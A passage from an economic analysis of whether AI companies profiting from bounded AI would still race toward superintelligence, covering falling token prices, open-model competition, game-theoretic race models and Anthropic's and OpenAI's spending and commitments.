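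Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition until competition was near the level of a typical industry, then fell. The rise was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close. British industry in the 1980s was very different from the AI industry, but the main condition, that rivals have nearly equal technology, seems to hold in AI.

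In the model, a firm that is a step ahead does no research, because its lead would never widen. Each time it advanced, its rival would immediately learn to copy its previous technology. Aghion and colleagues assume this immediate copying to keep the mathematics simple. Still, an AI company whose rivals could quickly copy everything except its latest model might have some reason to pause research until they caught up.

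In this model, as in Arrow's main case, an innovation is a way to produce something more cheaply. A company trying to escape its competitors could therefore make its bounded AI cheaper, faster or more reliable without making it more capable. Under this theory, a company has a reason to keep improving its product, but whether it has a reason to make its AI more capable depends on what customers will pay for.

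### The falling price of a fixed ability

Developers usually pay for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By December 2024, a model called Phi 4 scored higher than GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost 12 cents per million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates that the price of GPT-4's performance on those questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls came in the last year of Epoch's data, which end in early 2025, so they may not have continued.

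Costs are also falling for harder tasks. The forum post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* tracks the cost of reaching a given score on unusual programming problems. At that rate, the cost falls about 64-fold each year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower declines, with prices halving in about 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and about 1.55 years for the middle class. These figures understate how fast the price of a fixed ability falls, because the models in each class also improve over time.

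If prices fell at Epoch AI's rate, a company selling only GPT-4's level of ability on science questions would have to sell 40 times as much each year as the year before to keep its revenue steady. Its profit need not fall as fast as its prices, because better chips and software also make its own model cheaper to run. But its competitors get the same savings and can pass them on to customers.

Higher sales could make up for lower prices if customers responded strongly enough. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that a seller that cuts its price by 1 per cent sells about 1.1 per cent more tokens, based on sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The estimate compares sellers of the same model, so part of the increase comes at other sellers' expense, and total sales across the market should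 respond less. If a 1 per cent price cut raised total sales by only half a per cent, a tenfold fall in price would reduce revenue by about two-thirds. However, the 1.1 per cent estimate covers only the short run, and total use of AI has grown enormously as firms have found new uses for it.

The average price customers paid hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between about $2 and $4 per million tokens received. Companies that keep their models private seldom cut the price of an old model, and they often charge about the same for its successor. Customers therefore move to better models, and the typical token in December came from a much more capable model than the typical token in January. A company that stopped improving its models could keep its list price and still lose income, because the customers willing to pay that price would have moved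 to a competitor.

### Copies

Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A firm with enough computing power can sell access to such a model without paying to develop it. The number of companies selling access to models through OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and 14 open models each had at least ten sellers. Open models cost roughly 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured ability, a figure repeated in the 2026 version of the paper by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis.

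Arrow wrote that using information productively is bound to reveal it, at least in part, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. In AI, information can also leak through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. A company that sells its model's answers therefore gives potential imitators some of the material they need.

Using OpenRouter data, Nagle and Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that open models usually match the best closed ones within months. Closed models still handled about 80 per cent of tokens, though they cost six times as much on average. Some customers chose a closed model even when a cheaper open one scored better on tests. The tests may miss differences that matter to these customers, or the customers may trust a familiar company to protect their data and fix problems.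 In either case, a company doesn't lose all its business as soon as an open model matches its own.

Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December, although they say in their introduction that it stayed below 30 per cent throughout. They attribute the fall to popular new closed models, especially xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. This suggests that closed models regained share partly because their makers kept releasing new ones, which a company that had stopped improving its models could not do.

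Imitation also makes the next model less valuable, because rivals will copy that one too. But copies of the existing model reduce what the company earns if it stands still. Suppose that copies cut the income of the company in the example from 10 to 2, although no rival has built anything better. Moving up to 14 is then worth 12 a year, rather than 4, for as long as the new model stays ahead.

### How quickly customers move

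The leading model on OpenRouter typically held its place for only a few months. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point during the year. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that use of a new model rises quickly and levels off within weeks.

These frequent changes matter for the theory of pre-emption. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) points out that in Gilbert and Newbery's model research spending brings predictable results, so even a tiny lead lets the leader shut out its rival. In other models, a firm's past research doesn't improve its current chances, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one succeeds. AI companies build on their past research, but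 no company's lead in 2025 was secure enough to discourage the others.

Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 looks like a clear case of the replacement effect. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while the main competing models lost very little. Anthropic tends to charge about the same for each new version, so the immediate gain in revenue must have been small. By Arrow's reasoning, Anthropic had little commercial reason to release the new model.

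Comparing sales before and after the release, though, doesn't show what would have happened without it. Anthropic's share of use on OpenRouter reached about 50 per cent after the 3.5 and 3.7 releases, then declined as Google launched Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Customers who moved to the new Claude might otherwise have moved to Gemini. In the worked example, too, the income of a company that pre-empts its rival rises only from 10 to 14, and most of its gain is the loss it avoids. The data can't show whether a company is pointlessly replacing its own product or successfully defending it.

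OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily customers leave. It handles just under 1 per cent of the market, its customers are disproportionately young technology firms, and it exists partly to make switching simple. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, just over half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from more than three-quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used several models gave one of them over 90 per cent of their work. They seem to have been trying out alternatives more than dividing work among them. But a firm that relies on one model at a time may still replace it when a better one comes out.

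### What a better model earns

Better models tend to sell for higher prices. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ability index went with a price about 4 per cent higher, so a model ten points better cost roughly 50 per cent more. But ability alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices, and models with nearly the same score could differ in price by a factor of 100. A more capable model may also cost more to run, which would reduce the profit from its higher price.

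Most customers don't buy the best model. In December 2025 the best model scored over 70 points, but nine-tenths of the tokens came from models that scored 60 or less. Customers wanted more ability for some kinds of work than for others.

| Use | Average ability score of the models used |
|---|---|
| Programming | 51 |
| Science | 47 |
| Trivia | 37 |
| Translation | 32 |

Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to Claude 4 and 4.5, soon after each release, which is strong evidence that they valued improvement. But Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI promoted for its speed and low price, displaced Claude at the top of the programming category. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also won many customers in 2025 without being among the most capable models, seemingly more by expanding the market than by taking rivals' sales. Both companies competed successfully without offering customers the most capable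 model, as Aghion's account of cost-cutting innovation would suggest.

Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that cheap open models will win the customers who gain least from AI, while those who gain most stay with premium products. A company that stops improving its models while it has the best one starts out in the premium group. As open models catch up, its model becomes one of many that can do the same work, and the company must lower its price or keep its customers through something other than the model's ability.

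### Profiting from behind

A company that stops improving its models could still keep customers for several reasons. An insurer that has built its claims system around one AI would have to retest every procedure before switching to another, and a business that already keeps its records with one cloud provider may use whatever models that provider sells. During the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure, so many customers had little choice unless they were willing to use another provider. Old models can also retain users. Demand for Claude 3.7 remained substantial after Claude 4 appeared, which suggests that its users valued something that the tests don't measure.

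Translation is the clearest example of a market that doesn't need frontier ability. Its users choose some of the least capable models and pay about 17 cents per million tokens of text they send. By the standard index, sales are as concentrated as they would be if one seller had almost nine-tenths of the market. Lower-ability models also dominate role-play, which accounts for about 15 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter. These figures measure use, and a company can have a secure position in translation without earning much from it. At such prices, it would have to translate an enormous amount of text to replace the income from a universal AI office worker.

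Private data and regulation should better protect a company that stops improving its models in medicine. A company that reads mammograms with AI depends on labelled images, and it needs approval before hospitals can use its system. A rival with a more capable general model would still have to obtain similar images and prove that its system was safe. A company with the drug-designing AI from the start of the report would have the same advantages, plus patents on its drugs. Companies behind the frontier can stay in business in other industries too. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries, for example, stopped developing the most advanced chips and went on selling older kinds.

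A company selling AI for general office work has much less protection. It can't rely on one specialised dataset or one regulator's approval, and any general model of similar ability could do the same job. Habit and the effort of switching might keep customers for a while, but a price 90 per cent lower gives them a good reason to leave. The second premise is therefore most plausible for AI bounded in its subject area and least plausible for AI bounded only in overall ability, which is also the kind that could earn the most.

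A company that does manage to keep its customers may stop improving its models, but a rival may still pursue superintelligence. If the company in the example could keep an income of 9 after falling behind, it would leave the next model to its rival, which would still build it for an income of 8. The rival would give up only if those loyal customers, or quick imitation of the new model, reduced its expected income below the cost of 6. Translation may already be close to that point because many of its customers have no use for the extra ability, but programming was far from it in 2025.

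## How a rival's choice changes the decision to stop

In the last section's example, a company knew what its rival would do and could plan around it. Real companies have to guess, because each one's best choice depends on the other's. They also risk more than losing customers, since a company that loses control of a superintelligence will harm its rival too. Game theorists have built several models of this situation. Most have two governments as players, but much of the reasoning applies to any two rivals.

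### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the race to superintelligence has this form, each company does better by racing whether or not its rival does. Neither can then rely on the other's promise to hold back, because the other would gain by breaking it.

In a coordination game, the best choice depends on what the other player does. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects help should go for the stag, and one who doesn't should settle for a rabbit. Hunting the stag together and catching rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by changing plans alone, though both prefer the stag. If the race to superintelligence has this form, two companies that trust each other to hold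 back can do so without being forced.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Each team has some level of skill at building AI and chooses how much safety to apply. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Teams also differ from one model run to another in "enmity", which is how much they mind a rival's success. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that skill and safety both range from 0 to 1 and nobody knows how skilled any team is. Two teams with full enmity then run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for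 five. If two teams with full enmity can see each other's skill, the risk rises from a half to two-thirds, because a team with a close competitor reduces safety to stay ahead. The model can't show whether a company would stop, because it doesn't let teams stay out of the race.

### A race that pays along the way

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a limited form of that choice. Each of two countries either holds back, developing AGI at a baseline pace, or races, going faster and neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, so A − B is the first-mover advantage. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower one still gets there first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either races, both payoffs fall by c, which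 represents the danger of a catastrophe.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The following table shows what a player can expect when c is 5 and when it is 15.

| Cost of catastrophe | Player's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 5 | Hold back | 70 | 53 |
| c = 5 | Race | 77 | 65 |
| c = 15 | Hold back | 70 | 43 |
| c = 15 | Race | 67 | 55 |

When c is 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the players end up with 65 each when they could have had 70, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 15, racing is better only if the rival races, which makes it a coordination game. In general, racing against a rival that holds back gains a player (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, where (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. That product is 12 in the example, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination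 game when c reaches 12.

If a rival is already racing, c doesn't affect the player's decision, because the player bears it either way. Racing then gains the player the full 12, however bad a catastrophe would be. This result assumes that a second racer adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues say future work could change. If a second racer did add danger, a player might hold back even against a racing rival.

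AGI takes time to develop, and AI earns money in the meantime, so the second version of the model has many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the players collect interim returns, which are income from AI before AGI arrives. Each player gets C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, the racer gets F and the other gets E. The game ends when AGI arrives.

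Suppose first that each player chooses a pace and sticks to it until the end. On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before AGI arrives, which is nine rounds if p is 0.9 and one round if p is 0.5. A player that holds back alongside its rival therefore expects

0.5A + 0.5B + (p/(1 − p)) × C,

while a player that races against the same rival expects

(1 − x)A + xB − c + (p/(1 − p)) × F.

Holding back is better when the first sum is larger. Rearranging gives the condition for mutual restraint to be stable:

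((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With a first-mover advantage of 60, x at 0.3 and c at 5, the term in square brackets is 12 − 5 = 7. Restraint is then stable if C − F is above about 0.78 when p is 0.9, or above 7 when p is 0.5. The yearly reward for holding back has to be larger when AGI is close because it has less time to build up.

### Why a large income cancels out

If bounded AI brings each player an extra $100 billion a round whether it races or holds back, C and F both rise by 100, so C − F and the decision stay the same. As with the marginal gain in the first section, the decision depends only on the difference between what a company earns by holding back and what it earns by racing.

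That difference could favour restraint, because a racing company pays for research and uses computer chips that could have served customers. In the last section's example, the company earned $10 billion a year by stopping and $8 billion by building the next model, if no rival would build it, so C − F is 2. If each round lasts a year and the other figures are also in billions, the company should hold back when p is 0.9 and race when p is 0.5. It should switch to racing when the yearly chance of AGI reaches about 22 per cent.

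The difference could also favour racing. If customers move to whoever has the best model, a company that races alone gains business before it reaches AGI, which makes F larger than C. Restraint can then be stable only if c is above 12. Against a rival that races, holding back makes commercial sense only if E exceeds D by enough, but a company that stops improving its model while its competitor continues will usually earn less.

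In this arithmetic, the hundredth billion is worth as much as the first. A founder with more money than he could ever spend might stop because he cares little about A − B. Shareholders are less likely to be indifferent, because they can spend or reinvest any extra profit.

Players can also react to each other. In the version with punishment, both hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race until AGI arrives. The condition for restraint to be stable can be written as

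c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

Interim returns again appear only as differences, so adding the same income to C, D and F leaves the condition unchanged. If all three are equal, the condition in the example simplifies to c > (1 − p) × 12. With c at 5, restraint is stable at p = 0.9, where the right-hand side is 1.2, and unstable at p = 0.5, where it is 6. At p = 0.9, a player that abandons restraint has a 10% chance of gaining 7 before its rival reacts and a 90% chance of starting a mutual race in which it loses 5. The threat of that race can therefore make restraint stable, which the added income could not, but Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment works only if each side can detect what the other is doing.

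The size of the income could still matter in two ways outside their model. First, loss of control might destroy it. Suppose racing adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company's bounded-AI business, and that this business is worth 70 over the years ahead. The expected loss of 7 raises c from 5 to 12, which removes the gain from racing. A business worth more than 70 would make restraint stable even with equal interim returns. This is the same effect as in the first section, where a company earning $1 trillion could accept much less risk than one earning $100 billion.

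Bounded AI might also speed up AI research and so lower p. With c at 5, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the C − F required for restraint from 0.78 to 7. The two effects oppose each other, and the bounded AI that earns the most, a universal office worker, would probably produce both. If it doubled c to 10 and cut p from 0.9 to 0.5, restraint would require C − F above 2, which is still harder to achieve than the original 0.78.

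In this model, players who hold back are still building AGI. It arrives with the same probability each round whatever they do, and restraint affects only how safely they build it. If two companies actually stopped, nobody would collect A, and bounded AI would keep earning money indefinitely. But the winner of a race could presumably keep selling bounded AI too, so that income would still cancel out, except for the part that racing puts at risk.

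### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from a catastrophe to far exceed the value of winning. In their model, each of two states either pauses to make its AI fully safe, or races and accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They derive the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters on this scale. Those answers don't translate directly into a risk for one state's project, so the 15 per cent is best treated as an illustration.

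Four other quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence, and it makes a lead or a sprint matter less.

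Depending on these, the states are in one of four "worlds". Both race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. When the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, the formulas in the paper's appendix give the following ranges for the cost of catastrophe.

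| World | Two equal states | Frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance of winning at equal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Two equal states are each better off observing a moratorium, if the other does too, once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If its rival keeps racing, a state is better off pausing only once the catastrophe is about nine times as bad. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races can no longer be confident that speed will bring victory.

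These states don't give up superintelligence even when both pause. The moratorium delays them so that they can build it more safely, and in the formulas one of them still wins. The model therefore gives no reason to expect them to settle for bounded AI.

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, holding back means not building superintelligence at all, which is closer to what the claim requires. If neither side builds it, both get zero. A winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both sides lose D. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, so a side whose rival holds back should also hold back when

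q > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for the chance of doom is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent, because a side that builds a superintelligence has already used it. By the essay's formula, 50 per cent is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One commenter objects that winning could be as good as doom is bad, since the winner might control resources far beyond Earth. Individual leaders might also hope a superintelligence would save them from ageing and death, a point raised in the same discussion.

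Restraint becomes possible above the threshold, but by the same payoffs a side should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back exceeds (1 − q)W/(qD). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that chance must be above 90 per cent when q is 11 per cent, and above 44 per cent when q is 20 per cent. An agreement therefore needs almost complete trust when q is just above the threshold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also answers, doubts that such trust could last, because a lead of a few months might become permanent.

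Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think much less trust would be enough. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to stop the project, losing control of the superintelligence would be as dangerous as losing to an enemy, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore concludes that a state that accepts this assumption should prefer that nobody races.

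In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. For the argument to hold, a state that races alone must get 2 and the other 0, although the printed table has these figures reversed. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they believe that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. But a state that lacks even this much trust may race despite knowing the danger. They give the hypothetical case of a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. The United States would then build superintelligence if it considered a Chinese victory at least as bad as losing control.

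Powerful bounded AI would probably make verification harder. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic partly because they expect inspectors to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and because no economy would depend on superintelligence yet. But a company selling AI that can do any office job would own enormous data centres and constantly train new models in them. An inspector would have to work out whether the next model was just slightly better at office work or a step towards superintelligence.

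Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about the United States and China. In his simplest game, both countries choose to sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. The outcome is worse when they play repeatedly, or when he adds destabilising weapons and pre-emptive strikes. Only growing existential risk creates conditions in which they might cooperate.

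### How much the winner gains

In every model so far, the race is less dangerous when being first is worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which is decisive. A state whose AI is thirty steps along might dominate one at step fifteen, but not one at step twenty-nine. Large leads are hard to build because followers can learn from the leader's models, spies can steal them, and a desperate rival can sabotage or bomb data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might create a large lead, but it would also raise the risk that nobody controls the result.

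They illustrate the argument with a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides get 3 if they hold back and 2 if they race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. A state now gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and still does better by racing if its rival races, so even the slightest doubt about the rival is a reason to race. Restraint is stable only if racing alone is worth less than 3. The dangers they describe could justify that lower payoff, since a lone racer may also lose control of its AI.

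Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish player, because they may be mistaken about what the prize is.

For companies, imitation may shrink the prize further. If a rival can copy a new model within months, B is close to A. With x at 0.3 and c at 5, Abraham and colleagues' single-round game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once A − B falls below 25. They also mention a possible second-mover advantage, where the follower ends up better off by learning from the leader's expensive mistakes. In that case, nobody would race to be first. So the quick copying that the last section described as ruining a company that stands still also weakens its reason to race for superintelligence. But the advantage of being first would remain if a superintelligence could improve itself faster than others could copy it, or help its owner stop them from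 copying it.

### When the players are companies

A country that loses the race to superintelligence might lose its independence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary investment theory, in which a failed project costs no more than the money put into it. A company's losses would be closer to those in the ordinary theory. It may go bankrupt if it loses the race, but its owners can sell their shares beforehand, and it may be able to buy the winner's services like everyone else. Because a company would lose less than a country by coming second, its motive to race should be weaker.

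However, a company that considers only its shareholders' money also has less to lose from a catastrophe, which strengthens its motive to build superintelligence. Suppose its bounded-AI business is worth $1 trillion and it could gain another $10 trillion by building a superintelligence that it controls. Under the stag-hunt formula, with W at 10 and D at 1, it should build unless the chance of losing control exceeds 91 per cent. If the bounded business were worth $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. The richer company has more reason to hold back, but it would still take risks that anyone who counted the lives at stake would find unacceptable. Executives who expect to die in the same catastrophe as everyone else may well be more careful than these thresholds imply.

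The number of competitors matters too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates the programming behind AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company counts only a third of the danger it creates and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first. If they race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule instead held all three to the research effort that best served their joint interest, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

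Gan finds that the prize explains more of this gap than the shared danger does. Removing the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap, but the result depends on which of the two is removed first, and the prize's average share across both orders is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, that average falls to 44 per cent. These results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the prize's pull so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong that pull would have to be to explain such a race, but doesn't measure how strong it actually is.

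If one company in this model adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit of a common rule is lost. Adding more companies makes each of them race harder. If every discovery were published immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace because nobody could get ahead, but real companies publish late and keep some of their work private. Gan leaves income from customers out of the companies' payoffs, so it doesn't affect their decisions. Abraham and colleagues' reasoning implies that adding the same amount to every company's income would make no difference unless a catastrophe could destroy that income.

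In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-maximising firms could restrain each other without a government. Each firm can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in making AI safe, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm advances. Once the leading firm's AI passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing is stable, but so is pacing, in which firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as the threshold rises. When the risk is high, pacing is still stable but racing is not.

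Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 8 per cent a year if they raced and by 4 per cent if they advanced only as fast as safety allowed. Slowing down together is then worth more to them than racing together if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 4 per cent a year. The size of their profits doesn't affect this comparison, because if both firms earned ten times as much, racing would add ten times as much profit and a disaster would destroy ten times as much. In this model, a rich firm slows down only when the danger is high compared with the growth it gives up, and even then it keeps moving towards more capable AI as fast as safety allows.

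Companies also have some commercial reasons to avoid accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, but that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. Customers can leave a company whose AI keeps deleting files, but they could not switch to a rival after a catastrophe. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that companies work together on safety research. This would make a race less deadly, but could also make racing more attractive by lowering c. In the table of payoffs, cutting c from 15 to 5 turned a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

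Companies would find it harder to agree to slow down than to share safety research. A company can't bind its competitors the way a government can bind every company within its borders, and competitors who jointly agree to hold back a product may break competition law. They would also have trouble checking on each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A company could sell only bounded AI for years while developing something much stronger in private, so its rivals could not safely conclude from its products that it had stopped.

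## What AI companies want and how they have spent their revenue

AI companies already earn a great deal from bounded AI, so how they spend the money is a test, though an imperfect one, of whether they would still have a commercial reason to pursue superintelligence. No company yet earns so much that it could have run out of uses for the money. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Its latest rate of revenue is about 0.2 per cent of that. A company in this position might keep building better models because it wants superintelligence or because it wants more customers, and its accounts would look much the same either way.

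### How Anthropic and OpenAI spend their revenue

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a report on the company's securities filing. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing power it rented at short notice, which cost about $5 billion according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It also booked $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15 per cent, so the loss doesn't mean it loses money on its customers.

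How Anthropic divides its computing budget is better evidence of its priorities. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, equal to about 15% of that revenue, on serving customers and $9.7 billion, or about 60%, on computing and infrastructure for developing future models.

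A company satisfied with its present AI could have kept most of those 60 cents, but Anthropic would probably have lost more than it saved. Its revenue had grown to 14 times the roughly $1.2 billion it earned in the first half of 2025. If it had stopped improving its models in mid-2025 and its revenue had stayed at that level, it would have given up about $15 billion in six months, more than it spent on research computing in the same period. The loss could have been smaller, because firms were still finding new uses for the old models, or larger, because customers might have left for a rival.

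Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second, and the company has warned investors that it expects growth to slow further. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If revenue levels off while each new model costs more than the last, a company that wants only profit should eventually stop building them, so one that continues must have some other reason.

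OpenAI spent even more relative to its revenue, about $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on the journalist Ed Zitron's account of a leaked financial statement.

### What the spending commitments require

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Nolan puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments that the total leaves out. If Anthropic had to pay the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, more than its present revenue of about $68 billion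 a year.

The technology companies that own the data centres have made even larger commitments. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion. That total includes some leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It also partly overlaps with Anthropic's commitments, because Anthropic's payments to Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft help pay for their data centres.

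Anthropic must pay much of its bill even if demand falls, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. It told investors that it has to expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. But more revenue doesn't have to come from more capable AI. By Anthropic's own estimate of its market, $90 billion is only 0.3 per cent of what it could earn, and it might reach that figure by selling its existing models to more firms. That may not work for long, because customers for general office work and programming tend to move to whichever company improves its models.

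The commitments also change what the next model costs. Suppose a company could build a model that would add $10 billion a year to its income and cost $15 billion a year, of which $12 billion is for chips it has already agreed to rent. It owes the $12 billion whether or not it builds the model, so if it has no other use for the chips, building the model costs only another $3 billion. The company should then build it, although it would have rejected the project before signing the contract. But if customers would pay $20 billion to use its existing models on those chips, training a new model would mean giving up that income, and the company should keep serving the existing models instead.

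So commitments give a company more reason to pursue further capability when it has more chips than its customers need, and more reason to sell existing AI when it has too few. Anthropic seems to have been short of chips in the third quarter, since it rented them at short notice for significantly more than it pays under long contracts. In the first half of the year, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in $6.80 on average, yet it spent four times as much on future models. The average may be a poor guide to what extra customers would have brought in, because they might not have paid the same prices. Companies will be most tempted to use spare chips for training when the data centres now under construction open, particularly if demand has slowed by then.

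Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on the race for the most capable model is the best sales pitch. A company that agreed with him could stop racing and still pay its bills if it had enough long-term contracts. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June 2026, however, it had only about $10.8 billion of such future revenue under contract, and had promised at least $475 billion to cloud providers.

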